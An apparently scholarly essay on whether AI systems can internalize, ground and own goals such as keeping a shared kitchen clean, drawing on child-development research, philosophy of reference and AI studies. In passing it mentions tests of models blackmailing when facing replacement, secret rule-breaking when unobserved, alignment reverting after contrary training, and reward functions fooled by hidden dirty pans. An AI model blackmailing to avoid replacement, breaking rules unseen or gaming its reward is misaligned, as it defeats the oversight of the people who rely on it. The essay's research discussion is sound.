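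In *The Development of Self-Regulation in the First Four Years of Life*, Kochanska, Coy and Murray (2001) followed 108 children from 14 to 45 months of age and measured how willingly they complied with their mothers. In "Do" sessions, mothers asked their children to clear up toys from the floor. In "Don't" sessions, mothers told them not to touch attractive toys on a shelf within easy reach. Children showed committed compliance when, for example, they eagerly moved from one pile of toys to the next without being told. They showed situational compliance when they cooperated half-heartedly and drifted off unless their mothers kept stepping in.

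The researchers then observed the children alone. At 33 and 45 months, each child had five minutes to finish clearing up, and at every age each child spent eight minutes with the forbidden toys. Only committed compliance was linked to following the rules when alone, at the same age and later. The link held after the researchers accounted for how forcefully mothers used their power. In *A Longitudinal Study of the Roots of Preschoolers' Conscience*, Kochanska and Aksan likewise found that committed compliance in toddlers predicted internalization at preschool age, while situational compliance did not.

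These links were specific to the type of demand, so eagerly leaving toys alone did not predict finishing the clean-up. At every age, the children also found clearing up much harder than leaving the toys alone. The email and blackmail tests for AI are mostly "Don'ts", so a model that refrains from blackmail may still fail to carry out a "Do" such as wiping a hob.

Kochanska and colleagues' findings are correlations, and temperament may explain part of them. Children who were more fearful or better at controlling their impulses showed more committed compliance, mostly in the "Don't" sessions.

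In *Facilitating Internalization*, Deci, Eghrari and colleagues (1994) tested causes more directly with an experiment on an uninteresting task. They varied whether people received a meaningful reason for doing it, whether someone acknowledged their feelings about it, and whether the request conveyed choice. All three encouraged people to regulate their own behaviour afterwards. People tended towards integration when the setting gave more of this support, but when it gave little, they tended towards introjection, taking in the demand without accepting it as their own.

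Laurin and Joussemet looked for the same pattern in families. They recorded what parents said while asking 102 two-year-olds to clean up, and observed 85 of the children again at three and a half. Committed compliance improved more when parents had given reasons, shown empathy, offered choices and avoided pressuring language. It got worse when parents had relied on control, such as threats and bribes. The researchers ignored tone of voice because they considered a bribe controlling even when offered in a soft voice. They accounted for temperament and family circumstances, but didn't randomly assign parents to a style.

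### Reasons or a partner?

Much of what helped in these studies could be written down. For example, a note above the sink could say that burnt pans are harder to clean the next day, acknowledge that nobody feels like scrubbing after dinner, and give readers a choice between soaking and scrubbing. Vansteenkiste, Aelterman and colleagues (2018) also treat explanations as central to how learners come to endorse a task they don't enjoy.

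But a note can't do everything psychologists recommend. Reeve (2009) advises teachers to explain their reasons and use informational language, which a text can do. Reeve also advises them to give students time to work at their own pace and to accept students' complaints, which a text can't do. Deci, Ryan and Williams (1996) add challenges at the right level, informative feedback and personal involvement. Whoever writes the note can only guess how its readers will feel, while a housemate can find out whether someone left the pan because he was tired or because he resents the rota.

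Warmth between adult and child also seems to matter. Kochanska and Aksan (*Mother-Child Mutually Positive Affect, the Quality of Child Compliance to Requests*) found more committed compliance and more internalization among children who shared positive emotions with their mothers. Feldman (*Toddlers' self-regulated compliance to mothers, caregivers, and fathers*) linked adults' warm control to self-regulated compliance in 90 toddlers. But warm parents may also explain themselves more, and an easy-going child may make a parent warmer.

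A 1985 experiment by Parpal and Maccoby, which Laurin and Joussemet describe, comes closest to separating the effect of the partner from the effect of the reasons. Some parents learned to play with their children in a way that gave the children more say. A week later, an experimenter dictated requests over a radio to the parents, who repeated them to their children. Children whose parents had played this way complied more. Since the requests were standardized, the earlier interaction probably made the difference. This is good evidence that earlier responsive interaction can make the same words more effective, but the experiment measured compliance with a parent who was present, which is a weaker outcome than internalization.

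Evidence suggests that reasons given in text can help language models without such a history. In Li and colleagues' comparison of Model Specs, models that had read the reasons for their rules were much less likely to twist a safety rule to justify harm than models that had read only the rules. The cause may be quite different from the one in people. *The "What" and "Why" of Goal Pursuits* (Deci and Ryan, 2000) traces internalization to innate needs for competence, autonomy and relatedness. Nobody has shown that language models have such needs, and reasons may help a model simply by clarifying what a rule covers.

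### Is internalization the wrong picture?

Some psychologists think it is a mistake to look for the point at which a goal gets "inside" a learner. In the 1990s, Barbara Rogoff proposed replacing internalization with "participatory appropriation". As Zittoun and Gillespie explain, she held that people change by taking part in an activity, which prepares them for similar activities later, and that nothing static crosses a boundary from outside to inside. An advantage of this version of the participation metaphor is that researchers can observe the change without making any claim about the learner's mind, as when a newcomer goes from drying the dishes to running the rota.

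Suppose an AI kitchen assistant reads the house rules from a note on the fridge every morning. Its weights never change, so it has internalized nothing in the machine-learning sense. But the household trusts it with more of the work each month, and on Rogoff's view it may have learned a good deal because its role has changed. Her view also makes it seem odd to judge how well someone can share a kitchen by watching her work in one alone.

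Zittoun and Gillespie reply that this reads Vygotsky too narrowly and leaves out psychological development. Studying minds in their social settings is sensible, but it doesn't rule out studying more than that. They also review two attempts to repair the idea of internalization. Jaan Valsiner and Jeanette Lawrence argued that people take in meanings, rebuild them and express them in a changed form. Aaro Toomela described internalization as a process that joins sensory thinking and language into a new mental structure, which lets a person form ideas that go beyond what she can observe. A model trained only on text could not internalize anything under Toomela's definition, because it has no sensory thinking to join with language.

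Rogoff's own account also seems to need something like internalization. If taking part prepares people for later activities, something about them must last from one activity to the next. A housemate who moves to another city, for example, may keep the habits of her old household. People who deploy AI systems usually want to know how a system will behave in a new setting, so internalization remains a useful concept even if "inside" is a poor metaphor.

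Zittoun and Gillespie's own proposal includes both routes. They argue that people build up layers of experience by moving between social positions. A doctor, for example, takes in the patient's perspective most directly by becoming a patient, and a housemate sometimes leaves the dirty pan and sometimes finds it. Books and films can also guide people through an experience that they later draw on in their own lives. But readers build that imagined experience partly from their own memories, and they learn how to use books by interacting with other people. In this account, text influences people who already have a social life.

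### Five tests

Observing how a goal affects an AI's behavior in different conditions avoids some of the problems with the word "inside". An AI that has internalized the kitchen goal should pass five tests.

A robot should act on the goal without being prompted. Given a long list of chores that don't mention the next cook, it should still wipe the hob. It should also apply the goal in new settings, first in a boat's galley and then in a shared laboratory with no kitchen.

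An internalized goal should hold up under pressure to drop it, for example when a user in a hurry says not to bother. The pressure should make the goal harder to pursue without supplying a good reason to set it aside, because a housemate who abandons a pan to treat someone's burn hasn't lost the goal.

The goal should guide the agent even when no one is watching. Kochanska and colleagues could send the mother into another room, but researchers normally record everything a model does, so they can only vary whether the model has reason to think anyone will check.

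Finally, the goal should survive further training on something else. A simple measure compares a model that has learned the goal with an otherwise identical model that hasn't:

retention = (difference between the models after further training) / (difference before it)

A retention of 1 means the whole effect survived, and 0 means none of it did. In Tice and colleagues' models, the difference in misaligned choices on the questions with matching documents fell from 36 percentage points before post-training to 22 after it, a retention of about 0.61.

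A model could pass all five tests without caring about the next cook, so passing them would not show that it had integrated the goal in Deci and Ryan's sense.

### Stated values and chosen actions

Asking a model about its goals is a poor substitute for these tests. Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, asked models how far they agreed with 56 values, such as equality and social power, in 132 contexts (12 countries by 11 topics). In a separate task, the models chose between an action that expressed the value and one that went against it. GPT-4o-mini, for example, rejected social power in the context of health in Nigeria but chose the action that expressed it.

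Shen and colleagues measured how well models' stated values matched their choices using an F1 score, where 1 means perfect agreement. GPT-4o-mini had the best overall score at 0.56, and GPT-3.5-turbo the worst at 0.18. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.67 for the United States but 0.47 for the Philippines. These scores make the gap between statements and choices look larger than it is. They counted disagreement with a value as the positive class, so F1 leaves out cases in which the model both endorsed a value and acted on it. GPT-4o-mini's statements and choices conflicted in about 15% of cases.

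Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, included people in a similar comparison. They turned 3,000 requests for advice on Reddit into 15,000 questions, each with four possible actions that expressed different values. Ten models and 47 people answered a standard values questionnaire. Nine models also answered all 15,000 questions, Grok-4 answered 10% of them, and each person answered about 110. The correlation between the values they claimed and the values their choices expressed was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people.

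Each profile covered only ten values, so the difference between 0.32 and 0.41 may mean little. The comparison does show that, if most people have internalized goals, a weak match between stated and chosen values doesn't prove that a system lacks them. The ten models also made almost identical choices, with correlations of 0.99 or higher, whereas correlations between pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. If internalization leaves traces of a particular history, as Zittoun and Gillespie think, these models showed little sign of having different histories.

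Reasoning before responding does not reliably make models follow their stated values. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) had models state their values, reason about a situation and then write what they would say in it, across 4,941 scenarios. The dialogue often did not match the values they had stated. Checking and rewriting the finished dialogue helped more reliably than intervening in the reasoning.

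Models' reports of their motivation can still help predict what they do. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five models to rate their motivation for various tasks from 0 to 100. In separate sessions, the models chose between pairs of tasks and carried out the ones they chose. On average, models rated the tasks they consistently preferred about 12 points higher than the alternatives. But a short prefix could change both the ratings and the choices. Models told that a task was probably too difficult and that effort was pointless tended to avoid it, and they did it worse when they had to do it. A stated motive can therefore predict behaviour in ordinary conditions but no longer guide it under contrary pressure.

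All these studies used models that had been through both text prediction and post-training, so they can't show whether either route causes the gap. Except for the one by Nahum and colleagues, the studies also relied on models' answers about what to do or say in imagined situations, rather than on their actions.

### Returning to earlier habits

Further training raises a different problem, because a model may go back to what it learned first. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, call this tendency elasticity. They treat a language model as a program that compresses its training data, and derive a rule that resembles the behaviour of two springs joined end to end:

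N_1 × Δ_1 ≈ N_2 × Δ_2

Here N_1 and N_2 are the sizes of the pretraining and alignment datasets, and Δ_1 and Δ_2 are how far the model moves away from each after a little more training. If the pretraining dataset is a thousand times larger than the alignment dataset, the model moves a thousand times further from the alignment data than from the pretraining data.

To test this, Ji and colleagues trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of good behaviour, such as safe answers, and then on between 100 and 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models that had seen more good examples started out better but deteriorated faster, and could end up worse. The decline then levelled off, which they interpret as the model nearing its pretrained behaviour. The initial drop was faster in larger models, up to 7 billion parameters, and in models with more pretraining data.

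The experiment can't fully distinguish a return to old behaviour from the learning of new behaviour, because the later examples taught bad behaviour directly. In another experiment, Ji and colleagues found that training loss was lower when they moved a model back towards an earlier stage than when they moved it forward. But the two directions used different texts, and the earlier model's answers may just have been easier to predict. Ji and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not track elasticity through all of pretraining and alignment.

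If elasticity is real, it favours what a model learns early and from a lot of data, which is pretraining text. That doesn't show an advantage of text over participation, because the alignment data in these experiments were also fixed examples. A goal learned late through interaction would be at the same disadvantage, since conversations supply far fewer tokens than pretraining.

The ship experiment fits this picture fairly well, since contrary examples weakened what a model had learned about the charter more than what a model had learned about profit. Ordinary pretraining text may have inclined both models towards profit, though profit was also the simpler aim to follow.

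### Applying the tests to both routes

The table sets the experiments described so far against the five tests.

| Test | Text route | Participatory route |
|---|---|---|
| Unprompted | Passed in part: models that had read about well-behaved AIs chose better without instructions to do so | Passed for style: a model trained on a user's replies wrote in the way that user liked without a reminder |
| New settings | Mixed: values learned from cheese spread to art and transport, but OpenAI found no average effect in agentic tests | Skill at using feedback spread from mathematics to code, but nobody tested a cultural goal |
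| Contrary pressure | Passed in part: reading reduced blackmail by models facing replacement | Not tested |
| Unobserved | No average effect in OpenAI's tests, some of which allowed secret rule-breaking | Not tested |
| After further training | Mixed: the effect survived supportive training, but a few contrary examples could reverse it | Mixed: a model kept compatible preferences, but dropped old ones when the user's wishes changed |

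On this evidence, text alone can produce some of the behaviour that internalization requires, though not reliably. The participatory route has not been shown to do better, mainly because researchers have hardly tested it on goals. No one has taught a model the same cultural goal by both routes and then run all five tests.

The routes may differ in how well they preserve goals that a model already has. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends Ji and colleagues' account to individual training examples. On this view, the examples most likely to cause reversion are those whose target answers differ most from the aligned model's predictions. Example conversations written by someone else may often contain such answers. When a model learns from reactions to its own answers, training starts from something it was already likely to write, and an unrelated reply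 changes almost nothing. Learning from housemates' comments might therefore disturb an existing goal less than studying a new manual would. Researchers could check this by giving two copies of a model the same goal, teaching each the same unrelated skill by a different route, and comparing how well they retain the goal.

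## Does the route decide whether a goal is grounded?

A text-only assistant could internalize the kitchen goal without any direct contact with a kitchen. Whether the goal would also be grounded depends on what connects the assistant's words and internal states to the world. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether text can provide that connection.

### Three kinds of grounding

Sensorimotor grounding connects words to perception and movement. For the kitchen goal, it would mean the agent can recognize a greasy hob by sight or touch and tell whether its scrubbing is working.

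Referential grounding connects a word or an internal state to the thing it is about. The agent's goal would have to be about kitchens and the people who use them, rather than about which words tend to appear together. The agent doesn't have to be able to recognize anything for this. Someone who has never seen a samovar can promise to clean the one in the kitchen, and if it stays dirty, she has broken her promise.

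Social grounding connects a goal to a practice whose members can judge that someone has failed to meet it. A housemate who hides dirty pans in the oven has failed by the household's standard, whatever she thinks of her own work.

An agent can have one kind of grounding without the others. In *Communication, Vocalisation, and Language*, Wallis (2026) imagines a device with a telescope and a light sensor that turns on an indicator when the evening's first star appears. An observer who knows about planets can take the indicator to mean that Venus is out, but for the device it means only that light has hit the sensor. Similarly, a grease sensor on a hob would detect grease but have no connection to the next cook.

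In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) also separate sensorimotor from referential grounding. They add three other kinds, which connect words to other words, to stored facts, and to a shared understanding between speakers. They argue that only referential grounding decides whether a system's outputs mean anything apart from what people read into them.

### The case against text alone

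In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols inside a computer could mean anything to the computer. He called this the symbol grounding problem and illustrated it with someone who knows no language trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-only dictionary. The learner can look up any word, but each definition leads only to more unfamiliar words. Harnad was writing about AI systems that manipulated symbols by explicit rules, but Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that the same worry applies to language models, which work with vectors, or long lists of numbers. If those numbers record only how words relate to other words, the model, like the learner, seems to have no way to get from the words to what they mean.

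Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar argument in 2020 with a story about an octopus. Two castaways on neighbouring islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages, then cuts the cable and answers both castaways. It has never come across a coconut, so Bender and Koller expected it to fail when a castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult.

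Coelho Mollo and Millière think this prediction has held up poorly, because language models often give plausible answers to such questions. They therefore retell the story so that the castaways might never notice the change. This alters the argument, because in the original version the octopus's lack of grounding would eventually show in what it wrote, while in the retold version it might never show. On the retold version, better answers from a language model could not settle whether the model's words mean anything.

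In the blog post *Vector Grounding?*, Harnad (2023) accepts that people learn most words from other words. Someone who already knows "hot", "metal" and "pan" can learn "hob" from a definition. By his account, about 1,000 grounded words would be enough to define all the others in a dictionary. But a learner must ground those 1,000 directly, by being able to recognize and handle the things they name, and a system that has only text cannot do this. He thinks a language model that was also an autonomous robot would have a chance of doing so.

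If Harnad is right, text alone is not enough to ground a goal, but his condition does not require a tutor. A robot alone in a kitchen could learn to recognize and handle pans by picking them up and dropping them. It would need to act, which is one feature of participation, but nobody would have to respond to it.

### Completing a practice

Wallis (2026) gives the partner a larger role. *LLMs and the ZPD* combines Vygotsky's account of development with the idea that language models are sophisticated autocomplete. On this view, a model continues practices (recognizable sequences of activity) without thinking about the things involved in them. For example, a model that plays chess by writing moves is completing the performance of a good game, and it need not have any notion of a knight moving from one square to another.

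Wallis describes a simulated robot vacuum cleaner that reaches its food in a maze without representing the food or having "eat" as a goal. It stores sequences of its own behaviour, such as sleeping, going north, going west and eating. To choose an action, it finds a stored sequence that ended in eating and takes the next step. Similarly, a kitchen robot might wipe the hob after every meal because wiping has always come next, without representing that anybody will cook there later.

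Wallis argues that thinking with symbols, which stand for things and can be true or false of them, has to be taught through interaction. In one example, a toddler, Amara, wakes up and says "duck". She may only be associating the sound with her grandfather and an exciting morning. He assumes she wants something, guesses that it is a trip to the pond, and takes her there. If he is wrong, she can let him know. Amara first learns that the sound leads to a trip, and only later that it refers to the birds. Her grandfather helps her learn by treating her as someone who means things before she fully does.

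Wallis's story is a plausible illustration of how a child might learn to refer, but Wallis doesn't test whether a child or a machine could learn the same thing another way. Some evidence also counts against the claim that a system trained to complete sequences represents only sequences. Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss Othello-GPT, a small model trained only on written records of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found that it had developed an internal representation of the board, which none of the records described, evidently because keeping track of the pieces helped it predict the moves. The result shows that we can't infer what a model represents from the fact that it learned by completing text, though Othello is much simpler than a kitchen, and language models may not keep track of pans and people in the same way.

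In the later paper, Wallis argues that systems which think in practices have no symbol grounding problem, because practices consist of activities, which are internal to the system. That seems right for the vacuum cleaner, whose activities include moving and eating. It is less convincing for a language model, whose only activity may be producing text. Wallis seems to recognize the difference, suggesting that models have recommended glue on pizza because they have never tasted glue. A text-only model may be competent in the practice of talking about kitchens, but keeping a kitchen clean is a different practice.

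### Words that inherit their reference

Some philosophers think the case against text alone starts from a mistaken view of how words refer. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023), Mandelkern and Linzen compare two ways the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" could come about. Ants crawling through sand could happen to trace the letters, or a student called Luke could read the sentence in a short article and text it to a friend.

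The ants haven't said anything, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since Kurt Gödel proved the result. Luke has never met Peano, and his only substantial belief about him is wrong. If Luke's beliefs determined whom he was talking about, "Peano" would refer to Gödel. It refers to Peano because Luke picked up the name from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano.

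Reference can also depend on experts. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but someone who calls an elm a beech has still said something false about beeches. Similarly, a newcomer who can't tell limescale from grease can write "limescale" on the cleaning rota and mean limescale.

Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that a language model's words can refer to things even if the model has no experience of them. The text a model learns from has a history that connects its words to things, whether or not the model has access to that history. The crucial question is whether the model belongs to the community that uses the words. They think its ordinary-looking conversation is some evidence that it does, but they leave the question open, because belonging might require an intention, perhaps only an implicit one, to use words as the community does, and it isn't clear that language models have such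 intentions.

To make the conclusion more intuitive, they imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a screen for sending and receiving text. Izzy eventually learns to write messages such as "Get me out of here!" Most people would probably say that he had joined their language community and was referring to things he had never seen. But Izzy gets replies that depend on what he writes, which doesn't happen in pretraining. If he could read but no one ever saw what he wrote, it would be less obvious that he belonged to the community. The example is therefore better support for the claim that reference is possible without perception than for the claim that it is possible without interaction.

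Even if a model's words refer to things, its goals may not be grounded. Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether the words a model produces refer, and set aside whether the model itself refers to anything. The words on a printed cleaning rota refer to hobs, but the rota has no goals. The kitchen goal is grounded only if something in the agent is about kitchens and guides its behaviour.

### How internal states could refer

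Coelho Mollo and Millière address this by asking what a model's internal states represent. In the peer-reviewed version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), they give two conditions for a state to refer to something. The state must carry information about that thing, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information.

They argue that text can satisfy the information condition indirectly. People who have seen grease write about it, and their writing affects the model's internal states. Human thought often depends on similar indirect connections. Most people have never been near enriched uranium but can think about it because they have read or heard about it.

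The selection condition is harder to meet. The heart's function is to pump blood because pumping blood helped earlier animals survive and reproduce. Pretraining also selects some internal states over others, but it selects them for helping the model predict the next token. If a writer claims that cold water dissolves burnt fat, the model scores well by predicting that claim, whether or not it is true.

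Reinforcement learning from human preferences can introduce a different standard of success. If raters reward accurate answers, success depends on what really dissolves burnt fat. Internal states that help the model answer accurately persist because of the information they carry, and Coelho Mollo and Millière think this is enough for reference. They suggest more tentatively that pretraining alone could be enough in restricted domains such as board games, where tracking the state of the game is the best way to predict the next move.

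*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* uses the same general theory of representation but reaches a less favourable conclusion. It argues that a pretrained model's states represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning shifts what they represent toward human beliefs rather than the world.

The two accounts are hard to tell apart as long as the raters are right. But suppose every rater believes that rinsing a chopping board in cold water kills all the bacteria on it, and training rewards the model for saying so. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, the model misrepresents chopping boards, while on the rival account it accurately represents what raters believe. Coelho Mollo and Millière can reply that a representation may be systematically wrong, as when a prey animal keeps mistaking harmless noises for predators. But reacting to noises helped the animal's ancestors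 survive because some of the noises did come from predators, whereas the raters may never have checked a chopping board. Feedback from outcomes, such as a laboratory test of the board, would give a stronger reason to say that the model's states are about bacteria.

This argument supports the participatory route less than it might seem to. It depends on post-training introducing a standard of truth, not on anyone responding to the model. Preference pairs collected in advance, which belong to the text route, could introduce the same standard if their labels were accurate.

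### What blind people know about colour

People blind from birth know a lot about colour. They must have learned most of it from what sighted people say, which suggests that language can convey facts about experiences the learner has never had. Some defenders of language models conclude that a model's knowledge of the visible world can be grounded in other people's experience in the same way.

Harnad accepts the facts about blind people but not the conclusion drawn from them. He argues that they understand what they hear because they can connect enough other words to their own touch, hearing and movement. A blind cook may learn from others that burnt fat looks brown, but she has felt it herself while scraping a pan. Her knowledge shows that a person can do without one sense, not that a system could do without all of them.

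However, experiments on language models show that text conveys more about appearance than one might expect. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a 2022 study by Patel and Pavlick, who gave models a few colour words with the numerical codes that computers use for those colours, then asked for the codes of new colour words. GPT-3 did well, which suggests that training on text had taught it roughly how colours relate to one another. Another team compared 12 models trained only on text with 14 trained only on images. A simple mathematical transformation could match the internal representations of one group to those of the other, and the match was closer for larger models.

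These models had learned something about the structure of the visible world, but Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a matching structure isn't enough for reference. Such matches are easy to find. The sizes of the plates in a stack might happen to correspond to the heights of the people in the house, without the stack being about anyone. A structural match can contribute to reference only if the information and selection conditions are also met. So the evidence about colour weakens the claim that a learner needs the relevant sense for every concept, but not Harnad's demand for some direct contact.

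### Being bound by a practice

An agent couldn't learn from a camera or a good theory of reference what counts as clean enough in a particular house. Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of a community of builders, which Wallis retells, suggests why. The builders' whole language consists of calls such as "block!" and "slab!" A child learns by training, much as a dog learns to fetch, to bring a slab when the builder calls for one. The child may not know at first that the word refers to anything, but bringing a block when the builder called "slab!" is already a mistake, because it counts as one in the builders' practice.

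In his *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein argued that a rule doesn't determine how it should be applied. People can interpret almost any behaviour so that it fits a given rule, and a second rule about how to interpret the first would need interpreting too. "Leave the kitchen clean" could mean as clean as an operating theatre or as clean as you found it. Someone could add that counters must be free of crumbs, but people would still have to decide whether that includes the crumbs under the toaster. The household's usual practice settles such cases, including what people let pass and what they complain about. Wittgenstein also observed that thinking one is following a rule isn't the same as following it, since otherwise nobody could ever get a rule wrong.

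In the 1990s, the philosopher Robert Brandom developed a related idea, that making a claim means taking on a commitment. Someone who says "I've cleaned the kitchen" entitles others to rely on it, and owes them a reason if they find a pan in the sink. Speakers keep track of what each is committed to and entitled to say. On this view, an agent has the kitchen goal in the social sense only if others can treat it as committed to the goal and hold it to that commitment.

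Predicting a verdict is different from being subject to it. A model trained on many verdicts about other people's kitchens may predict very well what most households would object to, but that doesn't make it answerable to them. Similarly, an anthropologist might know exactly when members of a community would rebuke each other without being answerable to them herself.

However, being answerable doesn't depend on how someone learned the rules. A person who has only read the house rules is bound by them from the day she moves in, and her housemates can complain the first time she leaves a pan dirty. Social grounding therefore requires taking part now, rather than having learned by taking part. An agent trained entirely on text could meet this requirement once it joined a household, while an agent that had learned from attentive tutors could fail to meet it if it then worked where nobody could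 hold it accountable.

### Does an assistant that users correct already qualify?

Users often point out deployed assistants' mistakes, and this affects what the assistants do next. For example, if someone asks for a cleaning rota and then says "you forgot the oven", the assistant normally acknowledges the mistake and adds the oven.

Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, points out that nobody can look into another person's mind to check what a word is attached to. People judge that someone is talking about Paris by whether that person can answer questions, tell Paris in France from Paris in Texas, accept corrections and carry on the conversation. AI assistants now do many of these things. But Rhee grants language models at most a derivative form of reference, inherited from human practice, and denies that they take responsibility for what they say.

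That last difference matters most for social grounding. An assistant without lasting memory may add the oven for one user and forget it for the next, so the correction binds it only during that conversation. It can apologize, but the apology doesn't commit it to anything that the user could raise a week later. People may well complain to the company when its assistant keeps making the same mistake, but that doesn't show that they think the assistant has broken a promise, since they also complain about faulty dishwashers.

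An assistant that stayed with one household would come closer to being held to a commitment. It could remember that it had agreed to remind people about the oven, explain why it hadn't, and lose responsibility for the rota if it kept failing. It might also object to an unfair complaint, as a housemate would if people blamed her for someone else's pan. Most of this depends on memory and on the role people give the assistant, and training on more conversations wouldn't provide either. Ordinary correction by users meets the condition that others can point out failure, but it falls well short of holding the assistant to a commitment.

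### When has a goal succeeded?

Most arguments about grounding concern statements, but goals work differently. The statement "the hob is clean" is supposed to match the hob, whereas the goal of having a clean hob is met by changing the hob to match the goal. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. Because of this difference, training a model to make true statements about kitchens doesn't automatically ground its goals.

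Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss SayCan, a 2022 system in which a language model broke requests into steps for a robot. When asked for an apple, the model would list steps such as finding the apple and picking it up, and other software moved the robot. The robot acted in the real world, but nobody trained the language model on whether the robot succeeded. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore argue that the robot's body did nothing to ground the model's words. They suggest that meeting goals might provide its own kind of standard, but they leave the idea for further work.

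To pursue a goal, an agent needs success conditions it can apply. A written description and a learned reward function provide them differently. Suppose an agent has learned to score kitchen photographs from examples in which success always meant an empty sink and clear counters.

| Scene | Learned score | Household's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Empty sink, clear counters | 1 | Success |
| Pan in the sink, crumbs on the counters | 0 | Failure |
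| Dirty pans hidden in the oven, everything else clear | 1 | Failure |
| Clean kitchen, with dough left to rise for the next cook | 0 | Success |

The description "clean for the next person" gives the right answer in all four cases, but only to someone who can work out what the next person needs and see whether the kitchen provides it. An agent with only the description may be unable to score any of the photographs. The learned function scores all of them but gets the last two wrong, because it learned a pattern that fitted its examples.

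With a learned function, the agent also judges its own success, as in IMAGINE. If it always scores hidden pans as a success, it can't detect the mistake from its own scores. This is close to Wittgenstein's worry that there would be no difference between following a rule and seeming to follow it. People who use the kitchen can restore the difference by complaining when they find pans in the oven. A good description can also help, if the agent can compare it with its scores and notice that pans in the oven are no use to the next cook.

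So the two forms of success condition work best together. An agent can use text to learn what a goal is for, and experience in actual kitchens to learn how to apply it. Other people's responses matter most when text and experience have both led the agent to the wrong standard.

### Models that have more than text

The arguments of Harnad and of Bender and Koller concern systems that have only text. Many current models also take in images, search for information, run code and act in computer environments, and some control robots. But adding a camera doesn't automatically provide referential grounding. CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions, has a little sensorimotor grounding because it connects words with pictures. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that it still lacks referential grounding, because its training rewarded correct pairings and never tested whether a caption was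 true of anything beyond the picture.

They think a 2020 experiment by Hill and colleagues did better. An agent explored a virtual room, looked at unfamiliar objects and received sentences such as "This is a dax." The researchers then moved everything around and told the agent to pick up a dax, rewarding it if it succeeded. Its internal states persisted because they helped it find the right object, so they plausibly referred to objects in that virtual world.

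Recent robots extend this to physical settings. In a 2026 post for the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière point to systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series. Developers train these on combinations of images, language, the robot's bodily states and sequences of actions. At least some of the resulting internal states persist because they help the robot choose actions that make the world "come out a certain way". A goal needs this direction of fit, and SayCan's language model was not trained in this way. If the action sequences are recordings of other agents, though, the robot may still have trouble distinguishing between evidence from its own interventions and evidence from other agents' choices.

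When a system has several parts, it can also be unclear whether one part or the whole system has the grounded goal. A household assistant might combine a language model, a camera, a shopping tool and a file of notes about who likes what. The camera software can recognize grease, the notes include one housemate's need for a gluten-free worktop, and the language model decides what to do. Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the same question about representation, asking whether it is the base model, the planning part, or the whole system over time that represents anything. If only the whole system has a grounded goal, deleting the notes could change what that goal is about without any retraining.

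They also raise the possibility that such systems represent the world in categories that people don't use. A robot rewarded for clean hobs might track whatever visual pattern earned the reward, such as a certain kind of shine. That pattern might not match cleanliness or any other property people have a word for. The robot would be in contact with real hobs, and its goal would be about something in the kitchen, but not quite what the household wanted. Testing it on a clean matt hob and a greasy shiny one would help show which property it had learned to pursue.

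## Does the route decide whether a goal is the agent's own?

Even if a robot's goal is about real hobs and housemates, the goal can still belong, in some sense, to whoever gave it to the robot. Research on autotelic agents uses different standards from the philosophy of autonomy for when a goal is an agent's own.

### Working alone and governing oneself

Colas and colleagues' standard for autonomy is that an agent needs no outside language when in use. This suits engineers, because an agent that stops whenever people stop talking to it isn't much use. But the standard measures independence from input, which is different from self-government. A dishwasher on a timer can run all night without input, but it doesn't govern itself. And someone who has decided to keep the kitchen clean, but knows how forgetful she is, might ask her flatmate to nag her. The goal is hers even though she needs outside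 language to act on it. Colas and colleagues give a similar example, a Post-it note that reminds people to take out the rubbish.

### Endorsement, history and answering for oneself

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that persons are distinctive because they have desires about their desires. A tired housemate may want to leave a dirty pan and also want to wash it. If she wants the desire to wash it to move her to act, and it does, she acts on a desire she endorses. Someone who scrubs compulsively and wishes she could stop does not endorse the desire she acts on. Frankfurt also held that it makes no difference how a person came to have a desire, as long as she identifies with it.

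That last claim is hard to accept, because anyone who could implant a desire could presumably also implant an endorsement of it. In 1995 Alfred Mele imagined Ann, a philosopher who works extremely hard because of values she has developed over many years, and Beth, an equally talented but more relaxed colleague. Their dean hires brainwashers, who give Beth all of Ann's values overnight. Beth now endorses working at weekends just as Ann does. Mele concluded that only Ann holds these values autonomously, because the brainwashers bypassed Beth's capacity to control her own mental life.

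John Christman proposed a different historical test in 1991. Roughly, a desire is a person's own if she didn't resist its development, or wouldn't have resisted it if she had been paying attention. The test also requires that nothing was preventing her from reflecting and that she wasn't deceiving herself.

Andrea Westlund (2003) discusses people who happily defer to someone else about almost everything. On her view, such a person governs herself only if she is ready to answer for her commitments when others challenge them. She doesn't have to win the argument or stop deferring, but she isn't answering for herself if she meets every challenge by repeating what the person she defers to thinks.

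### Two identical robots

Suppose two kitchen robots have identical dispositions. Both wipe the hob for the next cook without a reminder, give the same reasons when asked, resist the same pressure and would change their minds in response to the same arguments. Neither remembers its training. One learned the goal entirely from text its developers gave it, and the other learned it from tutors who worked beside it for a year.

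| Account | Can it tell the robots apart? | What decides whether the goal is the robot's own |
|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | No | Whether the robot endorses being moved by the goal |
| Christman | Yes | Whether the robot would have resisted the way the goal developed |
| Mele | Yes | Whether training bypassed a working capacity to assess the goal |
| Westlund | No | Whether the robot is ready to answer for the goal |

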